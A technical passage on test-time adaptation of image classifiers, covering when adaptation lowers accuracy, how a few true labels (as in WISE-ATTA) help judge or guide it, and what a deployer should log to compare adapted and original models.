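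Every condition in which the transformation lowered accuracy by more than 10 points had a certificate above 3.9, but at least one harmless condition had a value of 8.9. Apart from the conditions with these large losses, those with higher values tended to gain more accuracy, probably because larger shifts leave more errors to correct. The certificate can therefore be used to warn of a large loss, but not to predict how much the method will help.

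The same check was nearly useless for Tent. On 57 combinations of corruption and severity from CIFAR-10-C, it accepted 4.3% of Tent's updates and kept 0.6% of the available gain. It rejected updates most often in the conditions where Tent helped most. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis explain that the certificate describes the features before the update, while Tent works by changing them. A learned prompt changes the features too, so a check made before adding it would probably have the same problem.

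### What a few true labels can decide

A few target labels can distinguish situations that look the same without them. In the three-input example, the original and adapted models disagree on the first two kinds of input, and in either situation the better model is right in about 73% of these disagreements. A deployer who labels 11 of the disputed inputs and picks the model that is right more often will choose the better model about 95% of the time, compared with 50% without labels.

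*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) uses labels to guide adaptation itself. Alongside updates like Tent's, it sometimes obtains the true label of one image in a batch of 64 and uses that label to update the last layer. This changes the model's weights, but the results give an idea of how much a few labels can help.

| Label budget | ResNet-50 error on ImageNet-R | Vision transformer error on ImageNet-Sketch |
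|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.8% |
| One label per five batches | 53.9% | 59.1% |

At this rate, ImageNet-R needs about 94 labels for its 30,000 images, and ImageNet-Sketch about 156 for its 50,000. Labelling one image in 60% of the batches was nearly as good as labelling one in every batch.

WISE-ATTA requests a label when many predictions in a batch are confident compared with those in recent batches. It then picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a running average of recent models. On a continuous stream of ImageNet-C corruptions with one label per two batches, this timing gave 54.2% error, compared with 54.9% for evenly spaced labels. ETA, the best method without labels in the comparison, had 56.9% error, so using labels reduced error more than improving their timing did.

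Late labels can do harm. With one label for every two batches, the vision transformer's error on ImageNet-Sketch was 58.0% when labels arrived immediately, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late. The ResNet-50's error rose only from 64.6% to 66.2%. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that a label can push the model in a harmful direction if the model has changed a lot since the label was requested.

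Late labels are safer for judging adaptation than for steering it, provided the deployer has saved the answers of both the original and adapted versions, because the labels still show which answer was right at the time. Labels are also more useful on images where the two answers differ, because the rest can't affect the comparison. Suppose the versions disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and a random sample of 100 disagreements shows the adapted version right 60 times, the original right 25 times and both wrong 15 times. Adaptation has therefore raised accuracy by about $10\%\times(0.60-0.25)=3.5$ points, with a standard error of about 0.9. Labelling 100 images from the whole stream instead would give a standard error of about 2.9 points, which is too large to be confident of any gain.

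For this comparison, a deployer would record:

- The answer and confidence of both versions on the same inputs, with the time, site and batch of each input.
- The version of the prompt, cache or notes in use, and the time of every reset.
- How often each version predicts each class, since a growing difference may be an early sign of collapse.
- The adapted version's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled source images.
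- True labels for a random sample of disagreements, and for a smaller sample of agreements, where both versions may be wrong.

The original version must be an untouched copy that starts without any stored prompt or cache. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis warn that comparing an adapting model with its own previous state can make harmful updates look harmless. If each update lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, no single update looks worrying, but 200 of them lower it by 20 points. If running both versions on every input takes too much compute, the deployer can run the original on a random tenth of them. With 10,000 images, that sample of 1,000 would estimate a 10% disagreement rate to within about one point.
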